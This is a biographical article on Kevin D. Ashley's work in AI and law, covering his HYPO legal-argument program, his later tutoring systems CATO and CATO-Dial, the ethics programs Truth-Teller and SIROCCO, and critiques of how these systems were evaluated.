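# Kevin D. Ashley: a career in artificial intelligence and law

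## From philosophy and litigation to computer science, 1973 to 1986

Kevin D. Ashley is a professor of law and intelligent systems at the University of Pittsburgh who builds computer programs that model legal reasoning. The best known, HYPO, dates from his doctoral work in the 1980s and argues both sides of a dispute by citing earlier court decisions. It won Ashley and his doctoral supervisor, Edwina Rissland, the 2022 CodeX Prize, Stanford Law School's award for computational law. He also co-edits *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, the field's journal of record. Ashley has worked since the early 1980s on how a machine could argue from past cases, a problem he took up after nearly five years of arguing cases himself.

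### Princeton, Harvard and White & Case

Ashley received his bachelor's degree in philosophy, magna cum laude, from Princeton in June 1973. He wrote his senior thesis on the philosophy of language for two major analytic philosophers, Gilbert Harman and David Lewis, and the department awarded it the Dickinson Prize. Ashley (2023), in *Curriculum Vita*, also lists a summer job in 1972 as research assistant to the philosopher Walter Kaufmann, critiquing two book manuscripts, including Kaufmann's translation of Nietzsche's *Die fröhliche Wissenschaft*.

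Ashley then earned a law degree cum laude from Harvard Law School in June 1976. His third-year paper, for Victor Brudney, was about what the securities laws require banks to disclose about problem loans.

That October he joined the New York firm White & Case as an associate and stayed until June 1981. He worked mainly on commercial litigation: contract disputes, products liability, securities suits, creditors' rights, antitrust and trademarks. Ashley took and defended depositions, prepared witnesses, drafted pleadings, wrote briefs, argued motions, negotiated settlements and took part in trials. Through a legal aid program at the firm, he also defended a medical malpractice case alone in a four-day jury trial, then handled the post-trial motion and the appeal.

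Litigators spend much of their time finding past decisions that help their client and countering the ones that hurt. Ashley later described wanting a program that could do much the same work.

### How lawyers argue from precedents

American courts, like English ones, follow *stare decisis*, the doctrine that courts should decide similar cases similarly. A precedent is an earlier decision that a lawyer uses to justify a result in a new case. The doctrine does not specify what makes two cases similar. Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2006) point out in *Case-based reasoning and law* that the answer can depend on one's viewpoint and on the outcome one wants.

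In his doctoral thesis proposal, *Modelling Legal Argument*, Ashley (1986) broke the practice into steps. A court's published opinion sets out the facts, the claims (recognized kinds of complaint for which courts grant relief) and the holding, which is the court's decision on each claim. A lawyer who cites the case is in effect proposing a rule that the same side should win wherever these facts recur. Ashley illustrated this with a deliberately bad argument, in which a defendant cites a case that an earlier defendant won, but the only fact the two cases share is that the plaintiff is a corporation. The citation amounts to the rule that corporate plaintiffs lose.

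The plaintiff's lawyer can answer in several ways. The simplest, and perhaps the best, is to cite a case that a corporate plaintiff won. Another is to distinguish the cited case, by finding either another fact in it that explains why the plaintiff lost or a fact that makes the present dispute an exception. The lawyer can also pose a hypothetical case in which a corporate plaintiff plainly ought to win. If none of these works, the lawyer can cite statutes, argue from policy, or object that the court that set the precedent has no authority over this one.

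Ashley's examples came from trade secret law, which protects confidential business information against improper taking or use. Courts look for novelty, secrecy and value to the owner's business. In a typical suit, the plaintiff alleges that a company making a competing product gained an unfair advantage by misappropriating information the plaintiff had developed. In *Midland-Ross v. Sunbeam*, the plaintiff had disclosed its technical information to 100 people and lost. In *Data General v. Digital Computer Controls*, the plaintiff won despite having disclosed its information to 6,000 people. The difference is that all 6,000 were bound by nondisclosure agreements, and a lawyer whose opponent cited *Data General* would point to that fact first.

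A hypothetical is an invented case used to test how far an argument holds. Ashley took his examples from oral argument in the US Supreme Court, where Justices interrupt counsel with hypotheticals. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios*, the studios' lawyer argued that Sony was liable for selling video recorders if it knew that buyers would copy protected programs. A Justice asked what would follow if producers did not object to the copying of about ten percent of all programming. The lawyer said that ten percent was too little to matter, and that a single protected program would be enough to make Sony liable. The Justice then asked whether Xerox would also be liable if it knew that somebody was making illegal copies on its machines. The lawyer conceded that, to be consistent, it would be, and the Justice called this "a rather extreme position."

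The proposed rule still covered the Xerox case but was much harder to defend there. Counsel in that position must find a relevant difference between the real case and the invented one or accept the embarrassing result.

Ashley also noticed that the Justices changed the facts systematically. In *Lynch v. Donnelly*, about a city's Christmas nativity scene, they varied the display's size, location and how religious it was, down to a barely visible crèche on a Christmas tree. Each change strengthened or weakened one side's case. Ashley described the Justices as moving the facts along "dimensions", which is also the name of HYPO's central device.

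### Why rules fitted badly

In the early 1980s, the obvious way to put legal knowledge into a computer was an expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and chains them to reach a conclusion. *AI and Law*, by Rissland, Ashley and Loui, describes two prominent attempts. By 1981, Donald Waterman and Mark Peterson at the RAND Corporation had built an expert system for decisions about settling product liability cases. At Imperial College London, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues wrote part of the British Nationality Act as a logic program.

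Both groups ran into the problem of open texture, which is that legal terms have no sharp boundaries and at some point there is no further rule to define them. For example, a program can apply a rule that makes a manufacturer liable for an "unreasonably dangerous" product only after somebody has settled whether the product is unreasonably dangerous, which may be what the parties are disputing. Waterman and Peterson suggested more and more refined rules for how courts had applied such terms, and Waterman estimated that valuing car accident cases with product liability issues would take thousands of rules. Ashley thought it would help to keep the cases themselves, since the rules that arguably apply to a dispute may contradict one another.

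Beyond vagueness, Ashley objected that experts in many fields that depend on persuasion don't reach their answers by applying rules. They solve the problem by whatever means, he wrote, then make it look as though the answer followed from the rules. If that is right, a program with a perfect set of rules would reproduce the form of a legal opinion but miss the thinking that produced it. In the proposal, Ashley offered this strong claim about how lawyers think as an assumption to build on. The research would show how much legal reasoning a program could do without relying on rules.

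Rules were useful for some legal tasks. The Imperial College work showed that a logical version of a statute could expose conflicts and ambiguities while drafters were still writing it, and by the mid-1990s government agencies in the Netherlands and Australia were running systems based on such techniques. A rule-based program is fairly well suited to a long statute that officials must apply the same way thousands of times, but not to advocacy, because two competent lawyers are supposed to reach opposite conclusions from the same materials.

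The alternative was case-based reasoning, in which a program solves or argues a new problem by comparing it with stored past cases instead of deducing an answer from general rules. When no rule settles the problem, or the rules conflict, the program can still cite a decided case and argue from its similarities to and differences from the new one. Ashley also thought cases could improve explanations, since an example can show why not to take a course of action by showing what happened to someone who took it.

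Anne Gardner's 1984 dissertation at Stanford dealt with what happens "when the rules run out" in contract law. Her program compared new facts with examples that were general patterns rather than full precedents. L. Thorne McCarty's Taxman II project on corporate tax included a theory of how opposing lawyers map a dispute onto rival examples. According to Ashley, however, no working program yet both reasoned with cases about open-textured terms and argued the two sides of an issue, and none used hypotheticals in the argument.

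### Amherst, 1982 to 1986

Ashley began graduate study in computer science at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in February 1982, eight months after leaving White & Case. His supervisor, Edwina Rissland, had come to law from mathematics. In her doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), she tried to build a system for navigating the connected definitions, theorems and examples that make up a mathematical subject. According to Brown CS Blog's *Diverse Career Paths* (2023), a friend gave her a short book of Supreme Court decisions early in her time as an assistant professor, and she noticed that the Justices "were talking about these cases the same way I talked about some examples". She began sitting in on classes at Harvard Law School, and a year later she had a fellowship in law and computer science there.

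Rissland brought a method from mathematics called Constrained Example Generation. Someone who needs an example with certain properties first retrieves a stored one that has as many of them as possible, then modifies it until it has the rest. A teacher who wants a continuous function with a sharp corner at zero might start from a straight line and bend it. A legal hypothetical can be made the same way, by taking an existing case and changing its facts until it raises the issue one wants to test. Rissland had worked this out for contract law in an early paper, *Examples in the Legal Domain*, which set up a framework for representing cases and generating hypotheticals from them.

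From 1982 to 1984 Ashley was a research assistant on Rissland's Constrained Example Generation project, with National Science Foundation funding, where he worked on legal hypotheticals. This work led to *Explaining and Arguing with Examples* (Rissland, Valcarce and Ashley, 1984), which described how to modify stored cases to generate hypotheticals that are stronger or weaker for one party on a given point of doctrine. It was also the first published account of dimensions. HYPO began as this generator of hypotheticals, hence its name, and only later became a program for generating legal arguments.

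Ashley's next assistantship, from 1984 to 1986, was on the Counselor project, which Rissland ran with Wendy Lehnert and David McDonald under a contract from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. McDonald and Pustejovsky explain in *The Counselor Project at the University of Massachusetts* that the group mainly wanted to study the structure of conversation and needed a strong program for people to converse with. A legal adviser suited them because two lawyers discussing a case leave so much unsaid, and because the right way to describe a case depends on the purpose. The group joined HYPO to Lehnert's English parser, PLUM, and to an English generator, MUMBLE. A new component, CICERO, sat between these and HYPO and supplied the inferences a listener would make.

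In the sample conversation, a software company, HackInc, wants to sue a competitor, SwipeInc, and Leroy Soleil over a program that automates some of a bank teller's work. After the attorney types in the situation, Counselor asks whether Soleil worked for HackInc and whether he later worked for SwipeInc. When both answers are yes, it suggests arguing that Soleil's employment carried an implied agreement not to disclose trade secrets. In 1986 the system could do little more than handle simple variations on this scenario. HYPO itself could neither read nor write English, so a person had to read each court opinion and enter its facts into a structured form before the program could use the case.

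Ashley received his master's degree in September 1985 and held an IBM Graduate Research Fellowship from 1985 to 1987. Rissland later chaired his dissertation committee. In the acknowledgments of *Modelling Legal Argument*, Ashley (1988) credits her with teaching him by example to look beyond his own expertise and to "structure, structure, structure" his prose.

### The thesis proposal of June 1986

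Ashley dated the proposal June 30, 1986. Given the facts of a dispute, the program was to find the relevant cases, pick the strongest one for a side and use it to argue a point. It then had to respond for the opponent, ask sensible questions about missing facts and explain itself in terms an attorney would accept.

Ashley limited the replies to those that work directly with cases: citing a competing precedent, distinguishing the cited one, and posing a hypothetical counterexample. He left out statutory arguments because statutory rules are rarely clear enough to apply without going back to the cases that interpret them, so the case-based replies had to come first. He left out policy arguments because they call for abstract reasoning about facts and legal concepts, which was harder. He did not think attacks on a precedent's authority were interesting enough to undertake yet.

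Ashley also said explicitly that HYPO was not a legal expert system. It was meant to produce points and questions that an attorney would find reasonable, not to reach the conclusion an attorney would reach or understand the cases as an attorney does. If it made a reasonable but wrong point, Ashley hoped it could exploit the weakness when told to argue the other side. It would succeed if it always made the most effective response available to it.

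This standard is fair to a program that argues both sides, but it is hard to score because there is no set of correct arguments to check against. Ashley planned three comparisons to make it more objective. The first would give lawyers or law students the same facts and case summaries as HYPO and compare their arguments with the program's. The second would load HYPO with every precedent cited in a real case and compare its arguments with the court's opinion. The third would compare the cases HYPO selected as relevant with those that a commercial search service such as LEXIS returned for the same facts.

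At that point HYPO held about a dozen leading trade secret cases. Ashley had used law journal articles to identify about thirty dimensions in the field and had eight of them working. He had not yet addressed how the program might acquire new cases and dimensions automatically or how efficiently it would run with many more of them.

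## HYPO and the doctorate, 1986 to 1990

By February 1988, when Ashley finished the dissertation, HYPO had grown from about 12 cases to 30 and from 8 working dimensions to 13. Ashley introduced HYPO's task with a story about an associate at a Wall Street law firm who has opera tickets for eight o'clock. At five, a partner asks the associate whether an oil company, Amexxco, can stop a former employee called G. Whiz from taking a program that analyzes drilling logs to a competitor. The associate is late for the opera and never finds the crucial precedent. Amexxco's own lawyer uses HYPO to find it and drops the firm, and the associate starts thinking about graduate school in computer science.

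The associate could have searched a digest or a database such as LEXIS, but those return cases that match an index entry or key words. The lawyer still has to work out how each case could be used and how the other side would answer it. Ashley wanted a program that chose cases by their use in an argument.

### Cases and dimensions

HYPO stores each case as a set of linked records for the parties, products, employees, agreements and disclosures. It uses these records to answer standard factual questions, such as whether an employee moved from the plaintiff to the defendant. An answer can be yes, no or unknown. The difference between "no" and "unknown" matters later because an unknown fact may be worth investigating.

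The dimensions build on these answers. Each has prerequisites, the facts that must be present for a comparison on that dimension to make sense. For the dimension about security measures, the plaintiff must make a product and have development information about it, the defendant must make a competing product, and the program must have some information about the plaintiff's precautions. Each dimension also has a focal slot, which holds the fact that makes a case stronger or weaker (here, the list of precautions), and a range, which specifies the direction that helps the plaintiff. More precautions help the plaintiff, while on the dimension for secrets disclosed to outsiders, more disclosures hurt.

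A dimension is a near miss when every fact it requires is present except the focal fact. If a client's account establishes that two companies make competing products but leaves out whether the plaintiff told any outsiders about its design, disclosure to outsiders is a near miss, and a lawyer would want to ask about it.

A feature qualifies as a dimension if, in at least one case, a court reached its decision because of that feature or in spite of it, so a lawyer who relies on the feature has a case to cite. Ashley did not offer the dimensions as a definition of a trade secret claim, and none of them is necessary or sufficient for winning one.

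According to the AI and law researcher Bench-Capon in *HYPO'S Legacy*, only three of the thirteen dimensions take more than two values in practice: the competitive advantage the defendant gained, the number of outsiders told the secret, and the security measures, which have eight levels. The rest are more like yes-or-no features. For example, a bribe to lure away an employee helps the plaintiff whatever its size, and the absence of a bribe doesn't help the defendant. Ashley's later programs replaced dimensions with factors, which are designed to be either present or absent.

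### Finding the closest cases

Ashley's fullest worked example is *Crown Industries v. Kawneer*. Between 1962 and 1964 Crown developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic door openers, and it later accused Kawneer of misappropriating its secrets to build a competing one. But Crown had sold units to five retail establishments, where the public could inspect them. It had also disclosed the design to another outside party, and to Kawneer while discussing a possible contract. Nobody had promised to keep the information confidential. A federal court in Illinois ruled for Kawneer in 1971.

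Ashley entered these facts as disclosures to seven recipients, none of them under any restriction. HYPO identified two applicable dimensions, disclosure to outsiders and disclosure to the defendant in negotiations, both of which favor Kawneer. Five others were near misses, including restrictions on the disclosures, security measures and a nondisclosure agreement with the defendant.

HYPO then retrieves every stored case that shares a dimension with the new dispute and arranges these cases in a claim lattice, a branching diagram with the new dispute at the top. Cases that share exactly the same dimensions with the dispute go in the same node. One precedent is more on point than another only if it shares with the dispute every dimension that the other shares, plus at least one more.

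HYPO compares precedents by which dimensions they share with the dispute, without adding up a score. As Bench-Capon points out, a precedent that shares three dimensions outranks one that shares two only if the three include the two. Otherwise the precedents sit on separate branches, each a different way of arguing the case. Fitting a statistical boundary between plaintiffs' and defendants' cases would have taken hundreds or thousands of examples, and it would have defeated the purpose because lawyers don't argue that way.

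The lattice for *Crown* has two branches. The branch for disclosure to outsiders holds two cases that defendants won, *Midland-Ross v. Sunbeam* and *Midland-Ross v. Yokana*, and one that the plaintiff won, *Data General*. The branch for disclosure in negotiations holds *Speedry Chemical v. Carter's Ink* and *Automated Systems v. Service Bureau*, both won by defendants, and *Space Aero v. Darling*, won by the plaintiff. HYPO also retrieved the real *Crown* decision from its files and put it at the top as the best match for its own facts, which was a useful check on the method. It then left that decision out when choosing cases to cite.

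A second, larger lattice includes the near misses. It is for finding cases that would become important if some further fact turned out to be true.

HYPO opens an argument only with a precedent that shares at least one feature favorable to the side citing it. A case can be closely on point and still fail this test. The plaintiff won *Data General*, but the only feature that case shares with *Crown* is that the plaintiff gave its information to outsiders, and Crown can hardly argue that it should win because it disclosed its secret. HYPO saves such cases for replies. On this test, Kawneer had four cases to cite and Crown had none.

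### Point, response and rebuttal

HYPO sets out its arguments in three steps, or "plies": a point for one side, a response for the other, and a rebuttal for the first. The exchange could in principle continue, but Ashley observed that it seldom does in legal practice.

HYPO's point for Kawneer is that the defendant should win because the plaintiff disclosed its product information to outsiders, as in *Midland-Ross v. Sunbeam*. The response for Crown distinguishes that case along the dimension the two disputes share. The plaintiff in *Midland-Ross* told 97 outsiders, by the dissertation's count, and Crown told only seven. HYPO supports this response with *Data General*, where the plaintiff won despite telling far more people than either. Ashley called this a boundary counter-example, an extreme case showing that a plaintiff can win on much worse facts.

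The rebuttal for Kawneer distinguishes *Data General* in turn. The people who received the information in that case were under restrictions, unlike those Crown told. Crown had also disclosed its information in negotiations with the defendant, which the plaintiff in *Data General* had not done.

In HYPO, the strongest response to a cited case is a more on-point case that the other side won. Ashley said that such a case "trumps" the point. If only one side can make a point that nothing trumps, HYPO reports that this side has the stronger argument. If both can, it reports that both have strong arguments, even if one side has more such points. Crown had no trumping case, so HYPO rated Kawneer's argument stronger.

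The Amexxco dispute gives an example of a trump. Whiz had signed a nondisclosure agreement and the company had taken some security measures, so HYPO cites *Eastern Marble v. Roman Marble*, in which a plaintiff with both advantages won. For Whiz, HYPO responds with *Amoco v. Lindley*, which the defendant won. That case shares the same two features and a third, since its defendant, like Whiz, was the sole developer.

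### Changing the facts

HYPO's output for *Crown* includes a note that the response would be stronger if Crown's disclosures had been restricted. To generate hypotheticals like this one, the program searches the larger lattice for a case that nearly works for one side, finds the dimensions that keep it from working, and proposes changing the facts so that those dimensions apply. It changes a copy of the dispute using one of five heuristics, such as making a near-miss dimension apply, strengthening or weakening the case along a dimension that already applies, or pushing the case to an extreme.

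Ashley had HYPO run the suggested version, in which everyone who learned of the power pack was bound to secrecy. *Data General* now shares two dimensions with the dispute, while the *Midland-Ross* cases still share only one. The response for Crown can therefore trump them, and HYPO's assessment changes to a strong argument for both sides. Kawneer still has the two cases about disclosure in negotiations, which the change doesn't affect.

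The output for this second run gives Kawneer no rebuttal to *Data General*. That looks like an oversight, because Crown's disclosure in negotiations still distinguishes the two cases, and HYPO had used that distinction in the first run.

A lawyer could also use some of the suggestions to decide what evidence to ask the client for. HYPO found no response for Crown to *Speedry*, but it reported that Crown could counter the case with *Space Aero* if Crown had adopted security measures and Kawneer had saved time or expense by having Crown's information. The second condition was unlikely to be met, since Kawneer had spent six years developing its own version.

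Bench-Capon judges that the finished system used hypotheticals less than one might have hoped, given that the project began with them. HYPO's suggestions typically move a dispute toward a case already in its files. The Justice who asked the studios' lawyer about Xerox machines was more inventive, since the example tested the lawyer's proposed rule without depending on an earlier decision about photocopiers.

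### Testing HYPO against the courts

Ashley evaluated HYPO by comparing its arguments with the courts' opinions in four cases: *Crown*, *Amoco*, *USM v. Marson* and *Structural Dynamics v. Engineering Mechanics*. He also compared its lists of citations with the notes in legal treatises, where scholars collect cases for and against a proposition. He concluded that HYPO's performance "compares favorably to that of judges and attorneys in actual legal cases".

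In *Crown*, HYPO and the judge relied on the same precedent, *Midland-Ross v. Sunbeam*. *Compare and Contrast, A Test of Expertise* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) quotes the passage in which the court cited that case in holding that selling the power packs was a public disclosure that defeated Crown's claim.

*Structural Dynamics* involved two employees who had developed an engineering program, left, and sold a competing one that copied its code. HYPO found strong arguments for both sides on the trade secret claim, but found the plaintiff's argument stronger on the separate claim that the employees had broken their nondisclosure agreements. The court ruled for the plaintiff on the agreements and never decided the trade secret claim. It remarked that without an express agreement the employees would have been free to use the information, because they had developed the program themselves. HYPO's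 results on the two claims fit that reasoning well.

HYPO handled the Amexxco facts, which Ashley modeled on *Amoco*, less well. Its best case for Amexxco was *Structural Dynamics*, which it found three ways to distinguish. One was that the agreement in that case referred specifically to the product, while Whiz's did not. It found no response to Whiz's best case, *Amoco* itself. Yet its summary was that both sides could make a strong argument, because only a trumping case counts against a point and neither side had one. A lawyer who read the full output would see that Whiz was better placed, but the summary doesn't show this.

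The evaluation used only four cases, and they were not a fresh test because all of them were in HYPO's own case base and the person who chose them had also written the dimensions and read the opinions. The facts came from the opinions too, so a judge had already sorted what mattered from what didn't, whereas a practicing lawyer starts with a client's untidy account. In 1986 Ashley had planned a comparison with court opinions, a contest with lawyers or law students, and a comparison with LEXIS, but the evaluation chapter includes only the first. The results are decent evidence that HYPO could produce recognizable legal arguments from well-prepared facts, but they don't show how often it would miss a good argument in a new dispute.

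### Purposes and values

HYPO can cite a case in which disclosure to outsiders mattered, but it can't explain why disclosure matters legally. In 1993 Donald Berman and Carole Hafner argued that this was a serious gap in case-based programs. Courts read precedents in light of the law's purposes, and a program that compares only factual features can't explain why one feature should outweigh another.

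Their examples were old property cases about wild animals. In one, a man was chasing a fox with hounds when somebody else killed it. In another, a man who made his living by luring ducks to his pond lost them when a rival frightened them away with gunfire. Neither plaintiff had caught the animals, but the duck catcher won and the fox hunter lost. One explanation is that the decisions served two purposes that are not among the facts of the cases, protecting people in a useful trade and keeping a clear rule about who owns a hunted animal.

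Ashley had considered a version of this objection in his dissertation. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that judges can work out the principles that best justify the existing precedents and use them to decide new disputes. Such principles would also tell a judge which similarities matter. Ashley replied that in a lawsuit, the side that stands to lose by a principle will dispute what it means and whether it applies. The preferred way to settle that dispute is to cite more cases, which raises the question of which similarities to those cases matter, and so on without end. HYPO stops the regress by starting from plain facts that lawyers can assert without citing anything. Ashley granted that principles play a real part in legal argument, but he thought it necessary to understand the simpler comparison of cases first.

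This is a persuasive reason for building HYPO in that order, but it doesn't answer the criticism. A judge with two good precedents on different branches of the lattice still has to choose between them, and HYPO offers no grounds for choosing. Bench-Capon traces a line of later research on values in legal argument to this critique of HYPO.

Ashley replied much later, with Matthias Grabmair, a doctoral student at Pittsburgh. Their value judgment model treats a decision as a trade-off between its effects on different values. In trade secret law, a ruling for the plaintiff may protect property and confidentiality but limit fair competition and the public's use of information. The program can then generate an argument that a new case calls for the same trade-off a court accepted in an earlier one. This fills the gap Berman and Hafner identified, but someone still has to decide which facts are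 relevant to which values, and opposing lawyers could dispute that as readily as they dispute a principle.

### From Amherst to the book

The dissertation's title page and Ashley's curriculum vitae both give February 1988 as the date of his doctorate. Some sources give 1987, the copyright year printed in the dissertation. The case records printed in the dissertation are Lisp code, and the implementation chapter covers changes to Flavors, an object-oriented extension of Lisp, although some sources describe HYPO as a Prolog program. The programming languages Ashley lists for himself are Common Lisp and Pascal.

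From October 1987 to May 1988 he stayed on with Rissland as a postdoctoral researcher and adapted HYPO to tax law in a program called TaxHypo. Trade secret law had developed mainly through court decisions, so TaxHypo tested the method in a field that starts from a statute. Rissland and another doctoral student, David Skalak, later combined reasoning with rules and reasoning with cases in CABARET, a program about the tax deduction for a home office. It applied the statute as rules and used precedents when the meaning of a term was in doubt.

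During the same period Ashley taught a course on computers and law at Boston University. He won the best student paper prize at a 1988 conference on applications of AI run by the engineers' association IEEE. In June 1988 he went to IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York, as a visiting scientist in the mathematical sciences and computer science departments. He spent the next thirteen months developing research proposals for using AI to help practicing lawyers.

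MIT Press published *Modeling Legal Argument: Reasoning with Cases and Hypotheticals* in 1990. Ashley describes the book as a substantial rewrite of the dissertation. The case base had grown slightly, to 33 cases by Bench-Capon's count, and there were still thirteen dimensions.

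## Pittsburgh: programs for legal argument and ethics, 1989 to 2009

Ashley moved to the University of Pittsburgh in September 1989 as an assistant professor of law, a research scientist at the Learning Research and Development Center (LRDC) and an adjunct assistant professor of computer science. At the LRDC, psychologists, education researchers and computer scientists study how people learn. Ashley also joined the Intelligent Systems Program (ISP), Pittsburgh's graduate program in artificial intelligence, and most of his doctoral students came from that program.

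Ashley's curriculum vitae lists September 1993 as the start of both his assistant and his associate professorship in the ISP. The date for the assistant professorship is probably an error for 1989, because the CV also lists him on the program's admissions committee from 1990. He received tenure in the law school in September 1993, co-directed the ISP in 1994 and 1995, and became a full professor of law and of intelligent systems in September 1998.

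HYPO was a program for practicing lawyers. At Pittsburgh, Ashley turned to law students, who have to learn the argument moves that HYPO made. The National Center for Automated Information Retrieval gave $15,000 a year from 1990 to 1996 for "A Socratic Tutorial Program for Law Students", and West Publishing, which owned the Westlaw database of court opinions, added $20,000 a year from 1993. The largest early funding came from a National Science Foundation (NSF) Presidential Young Investigator award, which Ashley won in 1990 and which provided up to $100,000 a year for five years for work on reasoning with cases in law and legal education.

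### CATO

The tutorial program became CATO, short for Case Argument Tutorial. Ashley built it with Vincent Aleven, an ISP student who finished his doctorate in 1997. Its cases, like HYPO's, came from trade secret law.

CATO describes each case by its factors, which are typical fact patterns that are either present or absent and favor one side. Factors are easier for students to compare than HYPO's dimensions, but some arguments can't be made with them. For example, CATO couldn't distinguish *Midland-Ross* from *Crown* by the number of disclosures, because both cases would have the same factor for secrets disclosed to outsiders. Bench-Capon describes a later revival of interest in dimensions among researchers who wanted to capture such differences of degree again.

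*Using a Well-Structured Model to Teach in an Ill-Structured Domain* (Aleven and Ashley, 1995) illustrates the method with a dispute called *Motorola*. Three factors favor the plaintiff: the defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement, the plaintiff had taken security measures, and the defendant had offered the plaintiff's employees inducements to switch jobs. Four favor the defendant: the agreement didn't specify what was secret, the plaintiff had disclosed the information to outsiders, competitors already knew it, and the defendant had developed its own version independently.

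The plaintiff can cite *Aries*, in which the plaintiff had a nondisclosure agreement and security measures, and won. The defendant can reply that the two companies' products were identical in *Aries* but not in *Motorola*, and that none of the four factors helping the defendant in *Motorola* was present in *Aries*. A stronger reply is to cite *Eaton*, which the defendant won and which shares those same two factors and three others with *Motorola*. This is HYPO's trumping counterexample, restated as a comparison of two lists of factors.

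At this stage CATO held 45 cases, each with a list of factors and a short summary. It did no active tutoring. Students could search for any combination of factors and display two cases side by side, but the program had no information about what the factors meant or why they mattered. Aleven and Ashley wanted to know whether students would supply that knowledge themselves or apply the lists mechanically.

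Ashley and Aleven tried CATO with 17 first-semester law students. Seven used it in pairs for two two-hour sessions, with Ashley as their tutor and Aleven typing in the searches. The other ten spent the same time in a class taught by legal methods instructors, where they used Westlaw to find cases and then argued against each other aloud. Other instructors, who didn't know the CATO model, graded take-home tests that the students took before and after the sessions.

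On the final argument questions, the CATO students averaged 41 percent of the available marks and the class averaged 46 percent. The class had also scored higher on the first test, by 56 percent to 52, but neither difference was statistically significant. The drop in scores between the tests means little because the second test had different questions and graders. Aleven and Ashley also included answers written by CATO without telling the graders. These scored 68 percent on the first test and 78 percent on the second, higher than any student's. Aleven and Ashley conceded that the program's answers might have benefited from being better organized or from being printed.

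With so few students, the trial could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. It also did not test the software alone, since one of its inventors sat beside the students. The transcripts are more informative. One student reasoned that security measures should not matter once a secret has been disclosed, and predicted that defendants would win every case with both features. He had CATO search for such cases and was surprised to find some that plaintiffs had won, so he refined his theory. That test would have been much harder with a full-text search.

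Another pair of students considered how the plaintiff in *Motorola* might distinguish *Eaton*. In *Eaton*, a competitor could have learned the secret by taking the product apart, which wasn't true in *Motorola*. The students answered that this difference hardly mattered, because in both cases competitors already knew the information. CATO could list the difference but had no way to argue that it was unimportant.

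### The factor hierarchy

Aleven's factor hierarchy let the program make that kind of argument. The hierarchy links each factor to more abstract conclusions, and links those conclusions to the legal issues in a trade secret claim. A link can support or oppose a conclusion, and it can be strong or weak. For instance, the information may be easy to copy from the product or known to competitors, and either factor suggests that the defendant could have obtained it without wrongdoing.

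To downplay a difference between two cases, where only one has a certain factor, CATO looks in the other case for a different factor that leads to the same conclusion. To emphasize the difference, it looks for a broader contrast between the cases that the difference helps to establish. Ashley and Aleven explain in *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (1997) that CATO blocks an interpretation that other factors strongly contradict. The same difference can therefore be important in one comparison and trivial in another.

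The hierarchy partly addresses Berman and Hafner's complaint that case-based programs couldn't explain why a fact mattered. CATO can connect a fact to a legal reason, but it has no general method for deciding which of two competing reasons should prevail.

*Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills* (Aleven and Ashley, 1997) describes a version of the program with eight argument moves. It could draw analogies, distinguish cases, emphasize or downplay a distinction, cite a case to stress a strength or excuse a weakness, and answer with a counterexample that was as on point as the opponent's case or more so. Students could now ask the program to generate examples of these moves.

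They tested this version for three weeks in a first-year legal writing course at Pittsburgh. Students who used CATO made statistically significant gains in basic skills, about the same as those taught in small groups by a highly experienced instructor. This is an impressive result for a computer tutor, since small-group teaching is expensive and most law students get little of it. But the CATO students did worse when they had to write a full legal memo. The program's own work, graded blind, was among the best in the class on the skills test but below average on the memo.

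Aleven concluded that the lessons had divided the task too neatly. This was a serious limitation, because the memo was closer to what a young lawyer has to produce. In *An Intelligent Learning Environment for Case-Based Argumentation*, he recommends teaching with examples that include the full complexity from the start.

### A courtroom version

In *Designing Electronic Casebooks that Talk Back* (2000), Ashley proposed building CATO's methods into electronic textbooks so that a student could argue with the book. He and Ravi Desai tested a small version of the idea, CATO-Dial, in which the student plays the television lawyer Perry Mason.

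In one exercise, a tavern owner sues the distiller Jack Daniel's over the recipe for a cocktail called Lynchburg Lemonade. Opposing counsel cites *Boeing*, which a plaintiff won, and the student has to distinguish it for the distiller. A novice might point out that the two drinks were identical, unlike the products in *Boeing*. The difference is real, but it helps the tavern owner. Opposing counsel attacks the argument, the judge agrees with him, and Mason's assistant whispers a hint to look for differences that favor the defense. The original CATO explained the same mistake in writing.

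In *Teaching with Dialectic Arguments vs. Didactic Explanations*, Desai and Ashley (2002) compared the two versions with 45 students who were about to enter law school. They randomly assigned 22 students to the courtroom version and 23 to the original. Only the last two of the eight two-hour sessions differed between the groups. The groups did about equally well on five of the six final questions. The courtroom group did significantly better on the sixth, which asked students to use their skills in copyright law.

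By then, however, only 15 students remained in the courtroom group and seven in the other. The rest had dropped out or done too little of the final work. The remaining students had similar scores on the first test, but losing two thirds of one group and one third of the other removes much of the benefit of random assignment. The result justifies a larger study but is weak evidence that arguing with a simulated opponent teaches more.

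### Ethics cases: Truth-Teller and SIROCCO

Comparing cases is also a common way to reason about practical ethics, where general principles seldom settle a hard problem by themselves. Ashley began studying this in the early 1990s with Bruce McLaren, another ISP doctoral student. A grant from the Andrew W. Mellon Foundation supported their early work.

Their first program, Truth-Teller, compares pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. A person enters each dilemma in a structured form that records the people involved, their relationships, the possible actions and the reasons for and against each. Truth-Teller matches the reasons in the two dilemmas, picks out those that appear in only one, and checks whether the circumstances give a shared reason more weight in one dilemma than in the other. For example, a duty to be candid might be stronger between a doctor and a patient than between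 strangers. The program then writes a short comparison in English.

Five professional ethicists graded 20 of these comparisons on a ten-point scale, as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. Scores averaged a little over six for reasonableness and between five and six for sophistication and for sensitivity to context. Comparisons written by people scored higher. The result was respectable for a program with no general knowledge of human life, although the people who entered the dilemmas had already identified the relevant reasons.

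McLaren's dissertation program, SIROCCO, used a larger and more realistic body of material. The National Society of Professional Engineers' Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on engineers' dilemmas, citing the society's code of ethics and the board's earlier cases. Many of the code's provisions are as open-textured as any statute. An engineer must put public safety first, for example, but the code can't spell out everything this requires when a client refuses to fix a building.

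SIROCCO represents a case as a sequence of events in a limited vocabulary. Given a new case, it first finds past cases with similar events, then checks how well the sequences match. The board's opinions connect provisions to specific facts, and SIROCCO uses those connections to suggest which provisions and earlier cases might be relevant to the new case. A provision thus gets its meaning partly from how the board has applied it, much as a legal term does from precedents.

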